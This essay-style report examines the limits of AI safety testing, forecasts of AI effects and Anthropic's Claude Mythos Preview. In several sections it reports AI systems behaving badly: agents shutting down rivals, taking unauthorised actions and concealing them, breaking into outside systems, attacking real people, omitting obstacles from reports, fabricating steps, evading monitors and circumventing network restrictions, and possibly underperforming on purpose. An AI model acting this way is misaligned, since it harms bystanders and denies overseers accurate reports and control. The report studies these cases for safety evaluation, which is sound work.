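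Testers also have to check successes, because the model may have seen the answer in training, guessed it, or found a shortcut the testers left open by mistake. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also switched off some of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons, and no human defenders were watching. The runs prove that the models can defeat this network in this state. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but cautioned that it doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

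The lower bound matters most when a developer argues that its model is safe because it is incapable. The developer then needs some reason to think that nobody else will get much more out of the model than its own testers did. Tests that give partial credit can help. ExploitBench, for example, checks 16 separate abilities on the way to a complete attack, so testers can distinguish a model that fails at the last step from one that fails at the first. The Forum also suggests leaving a margin for better techniques, or treating a result as valid only for a limited time.

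### What can improve after the test

The Forum warns that a model that fails a test with today's tools may pass it with later ones. Further training can have a similar effect. Safety training leads a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the ability usually remains, and people with modest resources have been able to recover it. Developers therefore keep versions of their models that rarely refuse, for use in testing.

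People can also combine models. Two models that each fail a test alone may pass it together if one has good ideas and the other is good at carrying them out.

Running many copies of a model can be enough to produce a success that testing missed. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of completing some attack on each independent attempt. A tester who runs it 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing no successes, while someone who runs 500 copies has a 99% chance of at least one. This works only where the attacker loses little by failing and failures don't alert the victim. The copies may also all make the same mistake, which would lower the chance of success, but agents that share what they learn could do better than this calculation suggests.

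Groups of agents may behave in ways that a test of one agent cannot reveal. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports an experiment in an artificial setting, where several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and ratings. Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent.

### Rare behaviour

When testers want to know what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do, they have to deal with the possibility that the worst behaviour is rare. Suppose they run 300 independent trials and the model never misbehaves. If its true rate of misbehaviour is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. The usual way to get an upper limit is to find the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

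(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.01

If a behavior never appears in 300 trials, testers can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 1%. The 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials without an occurrence. If people then use the model a million times, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 occurrences. Testers can't tell from 300 trials whether the real number is 10,000 or zero.

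| Independent trials with no occurrence | 95% upper limit on the rate | Occurrences this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 140,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Many published safety experiments are near the top of this table. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a study of AI agents in simulated workplaces, used 20 runs per model. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took unauthorised action in 19 of them and concealed it in 11. Twenty runs are enough to show that a behaviour is common in that scenario, but they can't rule out a rare one. According to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026), the researchers warned against using the results as a general safety ranking, partly because they had chosen scenarios likely to produce failures.

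The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers wrote 30 prompts and ran each one ten times, and the model's behaviour depends almost entirely on the prompt, they have closer to 30 independent trials than 300. The upper limit is then nearly 10%. The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every case. If their monitor catches only half of them, 300 trials with no alarms give a limit of about 2%.

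Developers can miss incidents when they review test records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity.

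Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is not a useful rate for estimating risk. Claude could not have reached an outside system without internet access, and Anthropic's first filter flagged only 9.2 million of the transcripts for possible access. All four incidents came from tests built by a single partner, which told Claude in the instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, although a configuration error had connected it. Someone estimating the risk needs to know how often that situation arises and what Claude does in it, and neither can be worked out from the overall rate.

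Even millions of trials without a failure only cover situations like those tested, and real use involves different kinds of situations. Many tests consist of a single question, but Anthropic points out, in advice reported by Ryan, that people extract harmful information gradually and that a model that handles the first message well may comply by the fifth. Users also have goals that testers didn't think of, and they connect models to systems that testers never saw. Exame describes how Claude Haiku 4.5, while producing examples of how to interact with web pages, came across a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police an invented tip. Its instructions prohibited several sensitive actions but didn't explicitly mention submitting forms. Repeating a test without such a form would never have revealed this behavior.

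### When a benchmark becomes too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score close to the maximum, so it no longer distinguishes between them. This happened to the public tests of how well models write software attacks. Cheng and colleagues explain that none of these tests was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it. Anthropic instead had the model look for unknown flaws in real software. This proved that the model had the ability but gave no scale for comparing it with its predecessors. Two new benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared in the weeks after the announcement.

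According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models could automate AI research had also saturated by August, and the company kept its rating of "low" risk with noticeably less conviction. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the previous edition, from February, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk.

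Harder benchmarks would help, but people need time to write and check them. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), a team from LASR Labs, AISI and other research groups tried to get more information out of the old ones. Two models may get the same score for a correct answer even though their transcripts show that one reached it directly and the other after several wrong turns.

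The team simulated saturation using past models. For each half-year, they took the three strongest models from the half-year before and picked out the questions that all three had answered correctly. They gave a language model pairs of transcripts in which two models had solved the same easy question, and asked it to judge which came from the more capable model. They estimated the ability of new models by comparing them in this way with earlier models of known ability. They then checked the estimates against the new models' performance on the harder questions, which the judge had not seen.

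The study measured ability with item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Its predictions for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026 had an average squared error of 0.26. The baseline, which assigned every new model the average ability of the earlier ones, had an error of 1.37, 5.3 times as large. The baseline is crude, but a developer can't make a better prediction from a saturated score. The improvement was statistically clear in coding and hacking, and weaker in science and mathematics.

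The method badly underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models, in early 2025. These models work through a problem at length before answering. The squared error was 0.24 for the three models of the older type released in that period but 6.20 for the five reasoning models, because the judge placed all five between 2.1 and 3.0 units too low. In the simplest version of item response theory, an error of 2.5 units is the difference between solving half of a set of questions and solving 92% of them. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts reduced the squared error only to 3.37.

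The researchers found that the method worked well when new models were simply stronger than the earlier ones, but not when they operated in a new way. A developer using it in early 2025 would have had reliable estimates for ordinary models and a large underestimate for the ones that mattered most.

### Models that notice tests or hold back

Conclusions drawn from tests assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, makes that doubtful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The figure doesn't show that the model believed it was being tested, or that it behaved differently as a result.

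If suspicion did change a model's behaviour, though, the effect on a test could be large. A model might misbehave in 10% of cases when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. If it is suspicious in 96% of trials, testers will observe misbehaviour in about 0.4% of them. They would then have a 30% chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 300 trials, even though its rate when the model did not suspect a test would be ten times the 1% limit they had calculated.

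A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse, because it may do things in what it takes to be a simulation that it would avoid if it thought people could get hurt. In July 2026, during an AISI hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

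Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating a model's bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when its reasoning mentions a simulation. Their findings support this, since a belief that the model drops when asked directly does little to excuse what it did. Companies may still be tempted to dismiss such behaviour on the grounds that the model thought nothing was real. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic told Congress that its own break-ins were best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

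OpenAI's models show the same trend. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He extrapolates from these two models that later ones in the series will always be aware of being tested unless OpenAI changes course. Evaluation awareness already makes disappointing scores harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests, and thezvi wondered whether it was holding back, which can't be determined from the scores alone. The Frontier Model Forum recommends investigating unexpectedly low results because they may come from a faulty test or from deliberate underperformance.

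Testers can look for deliberate underperformance by giving a model matched tasks that differ only in the stated purpose of the work. Suppose a model solves 40 out of 100 coding problems when testers say the work will make AI more capable, but only 25 out of 100 equally hard problems when they say it is for safety research. The gap suggests that the model could have done better on the second set. But testers would find no gap if the model held back equally under both descriptions.

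Testers can't rely on the model's account of why it did badly. According to thezvi, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, or abilities they could use without the company noticing. It also argued that they were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it didn't know about. The limitations it listed included the possibility that covert capabilities might be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believed. It rated the overall risk from misalignment as low.

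METR published its assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

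METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it couldn't check the underlying data, and it described its review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR says that Anthropic's feedback led only to minor changes and did not alter its conclusions. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

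METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic depends on what the models couldn't do in July, and inability is the hardest thing for a test to establish. The reason will not last if models keep improving. A developer that relies on it has to make the case again for each stronger model, using tests that the model may recognise and benchmarks that may already be too easy.

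## Predicting effects outside the laboratory

Even a developer that knew everything its model could do would have to guess what would happen after release, because that also depends on what other people do. Suppose a model can find flaws in the software that hospitals use for patient records, and criminals need 20 days to turn a flaw into an attack. If the software's maker repairs the flaw in 10 days and a hospital installs the repair 5 days later, the criminals are too late. If the hospital takes 30 days to install the repair, the criminals have 20 days in which to attack.

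Other people's reactions can also change the outcome, and no test of the model can measure them. Security firms may use the model to find the flaws first. Insurers may refuse to cover hospitals that install security updates late. A rival developer may release a similar model with fewer safeguards, in which case the first developer's caution would achieve little.

### Merton's account of unanticipated consequences

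In a 1936 essay, the American sociologist Robert Merton gave five reasons why deliberate actions have consequences that the people taking them did not anticipate. Mica (2015) writes in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* that sociologists almost unanimously credit the essay with starting their debate on the subject.

Ignorance is the most obvious reason people fail to predict the effects of their actions. They may act without knowing enough because nobody could know, or because finding out would take more time or money than it seems worth. A company that publishes a model's weights, for example, can't see what people do with their copies.

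People also make errors, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. For example, a school that has always caught copied essays by searching for matching text might keep relying on that search after its pupils get chatbots, which write new text each time.

Merton's third cause, the "imperious immediacy of interest", means wanting the intended result so much that one ignores other consequences. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that users had liked in trials, although some expert testers had said its behaviour seemed slightly off. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their doubts and impulses. OpenAI withdrew it within days and conceded that it should not have relied on the users' approval.

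Basic values can have a similar effect. Merton's example was the Puritans, who worked hard and spent little out of religious duty, grew rich, and became less pious as a result. A researcher who believes all science should be open might publish a model's weights on principle. If spammers then used the model heavily, governments might restrict what researchers can publish.

Finally, a public prediction can change what it predicts. Marx's prediction that workers would grow poorer encouraged them to organise, which helped prevent that outcome. Similarly, warnings that someone will break an old form of encryption persuade organisations to replace it, so the break does less damage when it comes. Warnings are therefore hard to judge afterwards, because the absence of harm could mean either that the warning was wrong or that it worked.

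Merton's list is more useful for explaining surprises than for predicting them, and its causes overlap. OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o, for example, could also count as error. In 2015 the political scientist Frank de Zwart argued that later writers had confused unanticipated consequences with unintended ones. A developer may expect that some customers will use its model for fraud, wish that they wouldn't, and release it anyway. The fraud is then unintended but anticipated, so the developer can't plead ignorance.

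### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that societies face a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, changing it has become slow and expensive because people and companies have come to depend on it.

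Collingridge still saw a way to control technology. As Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he wanted decision-makers to rely less on forecasts and to choose options that they could correct cheaply if those options turned out to be wrong. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost. Small units, low fixed costs and a range of alternatives help keep it low.

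A developer can withdraw a model in an afternoon if it runs the model on its own servers, but it can never recall weights it has published. Mistakes are therefore much easier to correct when the developer hosts the model, at least initially. If hospitals and banks build their systems around the model, withdrawing it will also do harm. Competition makes correction harder still. Collingridge thought rivals tend to put their effort into improving the same technology, and so stop exploring alternatives.

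He also described what he called a hedging circle, in which planners build power stations in case demand for electricity grows, consumers get used to plentiful electricity, and the resulting growth in demand seems to prove the planners right. Companies that build data centres in case demand for AI grows could end up in the same circle.

The main objection to the dilemma is that societies have controlled many technologies fairly well. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, draws on four decades of environmental and safety regulation to argue that new technologies often have familiar risks. For example, regulators don't need to understand a new engine in detail to know what burning its fuel will release into the air. Nuclear power and aviation are harder, because serious accidents are rare and have complicated causes, but engineers gave these systems several layers of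 protection and competent organisations run them. Collingridge saw nuclear power as the clearest example of his dilemma, but the article puts the eventual cancer deaths from Chernobyl, by far the deadliest reactor accident, at about 4,000, compared with 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired power in 2010 alone.

This objection is persuasive against the claim that control always comes too late, but it is less reassuring about AI. The same article finds that risks are hardest to control when they have a newly identified cause, depend heavily on how people and governments respond, or come from broad, loosely defined capabilities. Risks from general-purpose language models fit at least the last two descriptions.

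Other critics complain that Collingridge separated technology from society, as if engineers finished a product and the public then reacted to it. In practice, designers, users and regulators all influence a technology while it develops. Collingridge replied that the story of a technology obviously includes its social and institutional side. Genus and Stirling point out that he wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, but never explained how to identify them in advance or how to stop powerful interests from overruling them. Identifying them is hard for a general-purpose model, because it could affect almost anyone.

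### GPT-2 and the misuse that came later

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. Its *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four malicious uses the company could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and published a version 8% of the size. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work and that it wasn't sure withholding the model was right.

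In May OpenAI adopted a staged release. It would publish larger and larger versions, study how people used each one, and meanwhile share the biggest with selected partners. The second version came out that month, a third in August and the full model in November. This is close to what Collingridge recommended, since withholding a model, unlike publishing it, can be reversed. MIT Technology Review reported that the process had helped OpenAI anticipate malicious uses.

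But OpenAI could not control what other researchers did. According to CSET, several people reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI but later decided against it. By November other groups had released larger models, so withholding GPT-2 for longer would have achieved little.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model with its findings and a longer report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version half its size. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism,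 showing that extremists could do the same. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but warned that this was not accurate enough to use alone. For example, if 100 of 10,000 posts on a website are machine-written, and the detector catches 95 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the human posts, it will flag 495 human posts. Only about one in six flagged posts will then be machine-written.

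*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reports that people on forums about fraud, malware and misinformation discussed misusing GPT-2 a good deal in the spring of 2019. After that, OpenAI found fewer experiments with misuse and no successful deployments. Professional threat analysts saw no discernible change in the operations of state-backed groups. Discussion of misuse rose and fell with media coverage of language models, so OpenAI's own warning may have prompted some of it, as Merton would have expected.

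The paper cautioned that much more reliable models could change this, and they did. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had shut down five covert influence operations, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its newer models for tasks such as writing posts and comments. It added that the models did not seem to have noticeably increased the operations' audiences.

OpenAI had therefore been right in 2019 about what people would try to do with language models, but they did it with models other than GPT-2. OpenAI had given no date and no estimate of how much misuse to expect, so its forecast is hard to call wrong but deserves only limited credit. It expected benefits such as writing assistants, better chatbots, translation and speech recognition, but did not mention programming, which later became one of the main uses of language models. Its list of harms did not include school essays.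 OpenAI allowed for applications it couldn't yet anticipate, but that was too broad to count as foresight.

### An attack on encryption that nobody can use yet

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that would take far too long to solve. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could solve the problems behind most of today's public-key encryption. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore published replacements, including ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both rely on lattices (grids of points in many dimensions) with extra algebraic structure that makes the algorithms efficient.

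There was some warning that AI would find weaknesses in this field. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, another proposed lattice-based signature scheme, which its designers later withdrew. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers presenting results from an internal Claude model. One contained a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA asymptotically faster than earlier methods, meaning faster once the problem is large enough.

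Such an attack can be important in theory and useless in practice. Suppose, for example, the old method takes 2^n steps to break a key of size n, and the new one takes 2^(40√n).

| Key size n | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2^400 steps | 2^800 steps |
| 1,600 | 2^1,600 steps | 2^1,600 steps |
| 10,000 | 2^10,000 steps | 2^4,000 steps |

If everyone uses keys of size 400, the new method is much worse than the old one. But larger keys now add less protection than people thought. Making a key four times as long quadruples the exponent for the old method but only doubles it for the new one.

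The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, reached a similar conclusion about the real attack. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the panel found that the method would need far more computation against the actual standards than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical. The panel advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also recommended combining schemes that rely on different kinds of mathematics, in case one fails.

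NIST reaffirmed its confidence in the standards on December 3. It also promised a faster timetable for retiring older encryption but gave no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. On December 2, US security agencies had acknowledged that discoveries by AI companies affected encryption already in use, though they saw no immediate or widespread threat. thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, attributes that warning to unpublished work at OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the lattice papers, so those papers were probably not the main reason for the faster timetable.

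Nobody yet knows how far others can improve the attack. The panel expects improvements soon and sees whether they could ever make the real standards easier to break as the key question, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones. To judge how likely a better attack is, cryptographers would need to know what AI has already tried without success. Ten days before the release, Chris Peikert, a panel member, had asked AI companies to report failed attacks as well as successful ones, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026).

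Anthropic wrote that the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems, and the panel's assessment supports this, but the rumours still had an effect. On November 29 an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the panel's new website. The post had over 1.9 million views by midday, and some people took it to mean that Anthropic was about to announce a major break, although he denied this. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that after the release, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left people like him to reassure the public.

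*How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) puts more of the blame on commentators who didn't wait for the papers. Both criticisms have merit. Anthropic had shared drafts with outside cryptographers, which is good practice and probably helped the panel publish its assessment promptly. But rumours were easy to foresee once that many people knew part of the secret, and Anthropic could have said earlier that systems in use were safe from this attack.

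### The end of a hobby

Companies usually sell video games as finished programs without releasing the source code, which programmers can read and edit. Some hobbyists enjoy reconstructing this code by writing their own, converting it into a program and comparing the result with the original. A single game could take a team of volunteers years. TechSpot explained in October 2026 that this work suits AI agents because a computer can check every attempt automatically.

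That month 404 Media reported that decomp.dev, a site where these hobbyists followed each other's projects, was closing. The site's announcement blamed AI for breaking the community side of the work. The hobbyists' stated goal was to reconstruct games, and AI made that much faster, but many of them had evidently also valued doing it slowly with other people.

Someone who knew that models were getting better at programming could have predicted that they would soon be able to do this. Predicting that their success would make a community fall apart would have been much harder, because that depended on why people had joined, and developers' usual threat scenarios would not have led anyone to ask about that.

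### Which parts of the forecasts held up

Predictions were most reliable about the direction of effects and least reliable about their timing. OpenAI correctly named several ways people would misuse language models, and after the HAWK attack it was reasonable to expect that AI would find more weaknesses in lattice cryptography. But although OpenAI worried about misuse in 2019, the operations it described in 2024 used much better models. The cryptographers expect a better attack soon but don't say when, and NIST has not yet set its new dates.

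Predictions about the size of effects are harder to judge, because OpenAI never estimated how much misuse there would be. The cryptographers could state precisely how much computation the attack takes now, because that is a mathematical question that doesn't depend on how people behave, but they could not say how much less it will take in future. OpenAI foresaw that readers would have to be more sceptical, but it left out programmers and teachers. Thinking of people who rebuild old games for fun would have taken unusual imagination.

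Three cases are far too few to show that forecasts of AI's effects usually get the direction right and the date wrong. They are also an odd sample. People remember GPT-2 because OpenAI's warning was famous, the lattice results are less than a week old, and nobody seems to have published a checkable forecast about game decompilation. A fair test would need a large set of dated predictions, recorded before their outcomes were known.

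## Claude Mythos Preview and whether a developer's surprise is sincere

Anthropic published a few dated predictions about AI and hacking in the months before it announced Claude Mythos Preview. This makes its case easier to judge than most, because anyone can compare those predictions with what the company later reported.

### From October to April

Anthropic made the first prediction in October 2025. Its *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of a set of hacking-competition challenges when it had ten attempts at each, about double the rate of a model from that February. The company called this an inflection point and wrote that progress could become quite fast. On February 5, 2026, it released Claude Opus 4.6, which had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software with little or no prompting, according to Axios'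 *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026).

Mythos Preview followed within weeks. Anthropic held it back for the new 24-hour review, which looked for signs that the model would act against the company, and opened it to staff on February 24. Anthropic found that the model refused to steal its own weights even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes made up steps it hadn't carried out. Although the review didn't look for new hacking skills, it is evidence that Anthropic expected more than an ordinary successor, because otherwise the company would have had little reason to introduce it.

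Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) conclude in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that checks before deployment can't be the main means of control, because the worst behaviour appeared only in later use. They would rely more on releasing a model in stages and monitoring it as it works.

In early March Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity. Opus 4.6 was much worse at exploiting the flaws, succeeding in only two of several hundred attempts, at a cost of about $4,000. Anthropic wrote that this gave defenders the advantage, but that the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them was unlikely to last very long.

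Anthropic may already have known the outcome when it made what looks like a good forecast. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) covered the work on March 6, ten days after Anthropic's staff had begun using Mythos Preview. If they had already seen the new model write exploits, the company was presenting something it knew as a prediction. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the technical post that accompanied the announcement on April 7, describes findings made "over the past month", which would put the start of testing at about the same time as the forecast. The public dates don't settle which came first, but a log showing when the model first wrote a working exploit would.

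On March 26, Fortune (2026) reported on a draft blog post that Anthropic had accidentally left in a publicly searchable data store. According to the draft, Anthropic believed that the new model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. The alarm therefore predated the announcement by at least twelve days. However, Anthropic wrote the draft for publication, so it is weaker evidence of the company's private opinion than an internal email would be.

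The restricted release, called Project Glasswing, gave access to companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft and to more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered them $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

### What "not explicitly trained" leaves open

Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have these abilities. The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported this to mean that Anthropic had not trained the model on security-related tasks, which is a much broader claim and doesn't follow from what Anthropic wrote.

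In 2025, Anthropic assigned a small research team to make an earlier model, Sonnet 4.5, better at finding and repairing security flaws. It deliberately avoided improvements that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation or writing malware. The April statement could still be literally true if some of that work carried over into Mythos Preview, because a team can thoroughly train a model to find flaws, which is the first step in exploiting them, without ever giving it an exercise in exploitation.

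Training may also have rewarded break-ins that nobody asked for. While reviewing reinforcement learning, Anthropic noticed that the model occasionally got around network restrictions and downloaded data that let it skip its assigned work. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. When this earned a good score, the training algorithm would have made similar actions more likely. The effect was probably small because successes were so rare, but they were an early sign, visible during training, that the model could get around restrictions when doing so was useful.

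Anthropic's statement was about training, but people often took it as an admission of surprise. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, describes meeting people who believed, after reading a newspaper column, that the skill had appeared unexpectedly and terrified those who studied it. Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, wrote that the abilities had emerged very quickly but that "it should be no surprise" that models are getting better at writing exploits, since most of the work is combining known techniques. Anthropic did admit surprise at the reckless behaviour of early versions in internal use, but that concerns the model's propensities rather than its abilities.

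Anthropic foresaw and said that models would soon be able to exploit the flaws they found, but it had not said publicly that its next model would do this in most of its attempts.

### How big the jump was

Anthropic repeated the Firefox test with Mythos Preview. The model produced a working exploit 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. The system card describes a test of 250 attempts. If these are the same runs, Mythos Preview succeeded 72% of the time, compared with about 1% or less for Opus 4.6.

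The test used a version of Firefox without its sandbox (the barrier that keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer) or its other outer defences. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's 181 successes relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already repaired. In all, Mythos Preview could exploit four different flaws and Opus 4.6 could exploit one, so the increase is fourfold by number of flaws and ninetyfold by number of successful attempts. The larger figure still matters because an attacker needs only one flaw that works reliably.

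The British government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, says that the model completed 73% of expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It failed to finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. Neither network had active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

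Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 completed 16, which seems like a moderate improvement. But in the same runs, completed attacks rose from none to three in ten, which seems like a new ability. Much of the later argument about Mythos Preview came from people choosing different measures.

### Ahead of the trend

Anthropic also tracks its models on an index of general capability, which it adapted from one by Epoch AI. The index combines hundreds of benchmarks into a single score. It uses item response theory, so models can be compared even if they haven't all taken the same tests. Up to Opus 4.6, the scores of Anthropic's best models had risen along a fairly straight line, by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line. At the old pace, gaining 5.8 points would take

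5.8 / 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years

or about five months. Someone extending the line would have expected a model this strong in September, and Anthropic announced it in April.

The system card gives a more dramatic measure, the slope ratio. Anthropic calculates it by splitting its models' history at some point, fitting one line to the scores before the split and another to the scores after it, and dividing the later slope by the earlier one.

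| Where the history splits | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Some commentators multiplied the higher ratio by the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and concluded that Anthropic had made more than eight months of progress in that time. The distance above the line gives a slightly lower figure. The model was five months ahead, and adding the two months that had passed makes about seven months of progress.

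The high ratio is sensitive to release dates because it depends almost entirely on two models released close together. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, it would have been about 3.5 points above the line, or three months ahead, and the average rate of gain since Opus 4.6 would have halved. Companies choose release dates for many reasons, so the lead in months is the safer measure. Even that is uncertain, because Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was only 1.0 point above the old line, so Mythos Preview alone was poor evidence of a lasting change of pace.

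Anthropic attributed the jump to particular advances by its human researchers. It gave outside reviewers more detail but told the public little, because the research was commercially sensitive. If its account is right, people inside the company had reasons, unavailable to anyone extending the public trend, to expect an unusually strong model. Anthropic could then have foreseen a general jump, but those reasons wouldn't have shown how much of it would be in hacking.

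### The charge of exaggeration

The day after the announcement, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, wrote that he felt the public had been "played". His article *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement was overblown* argued that Anthropic had tested the model with important defences switched off, that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos Preview was only incrementally better than other recent models. Newport, a computer scientist, made a similar case. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that Anthropic had left out the evidence outsiders would need to check its claims.

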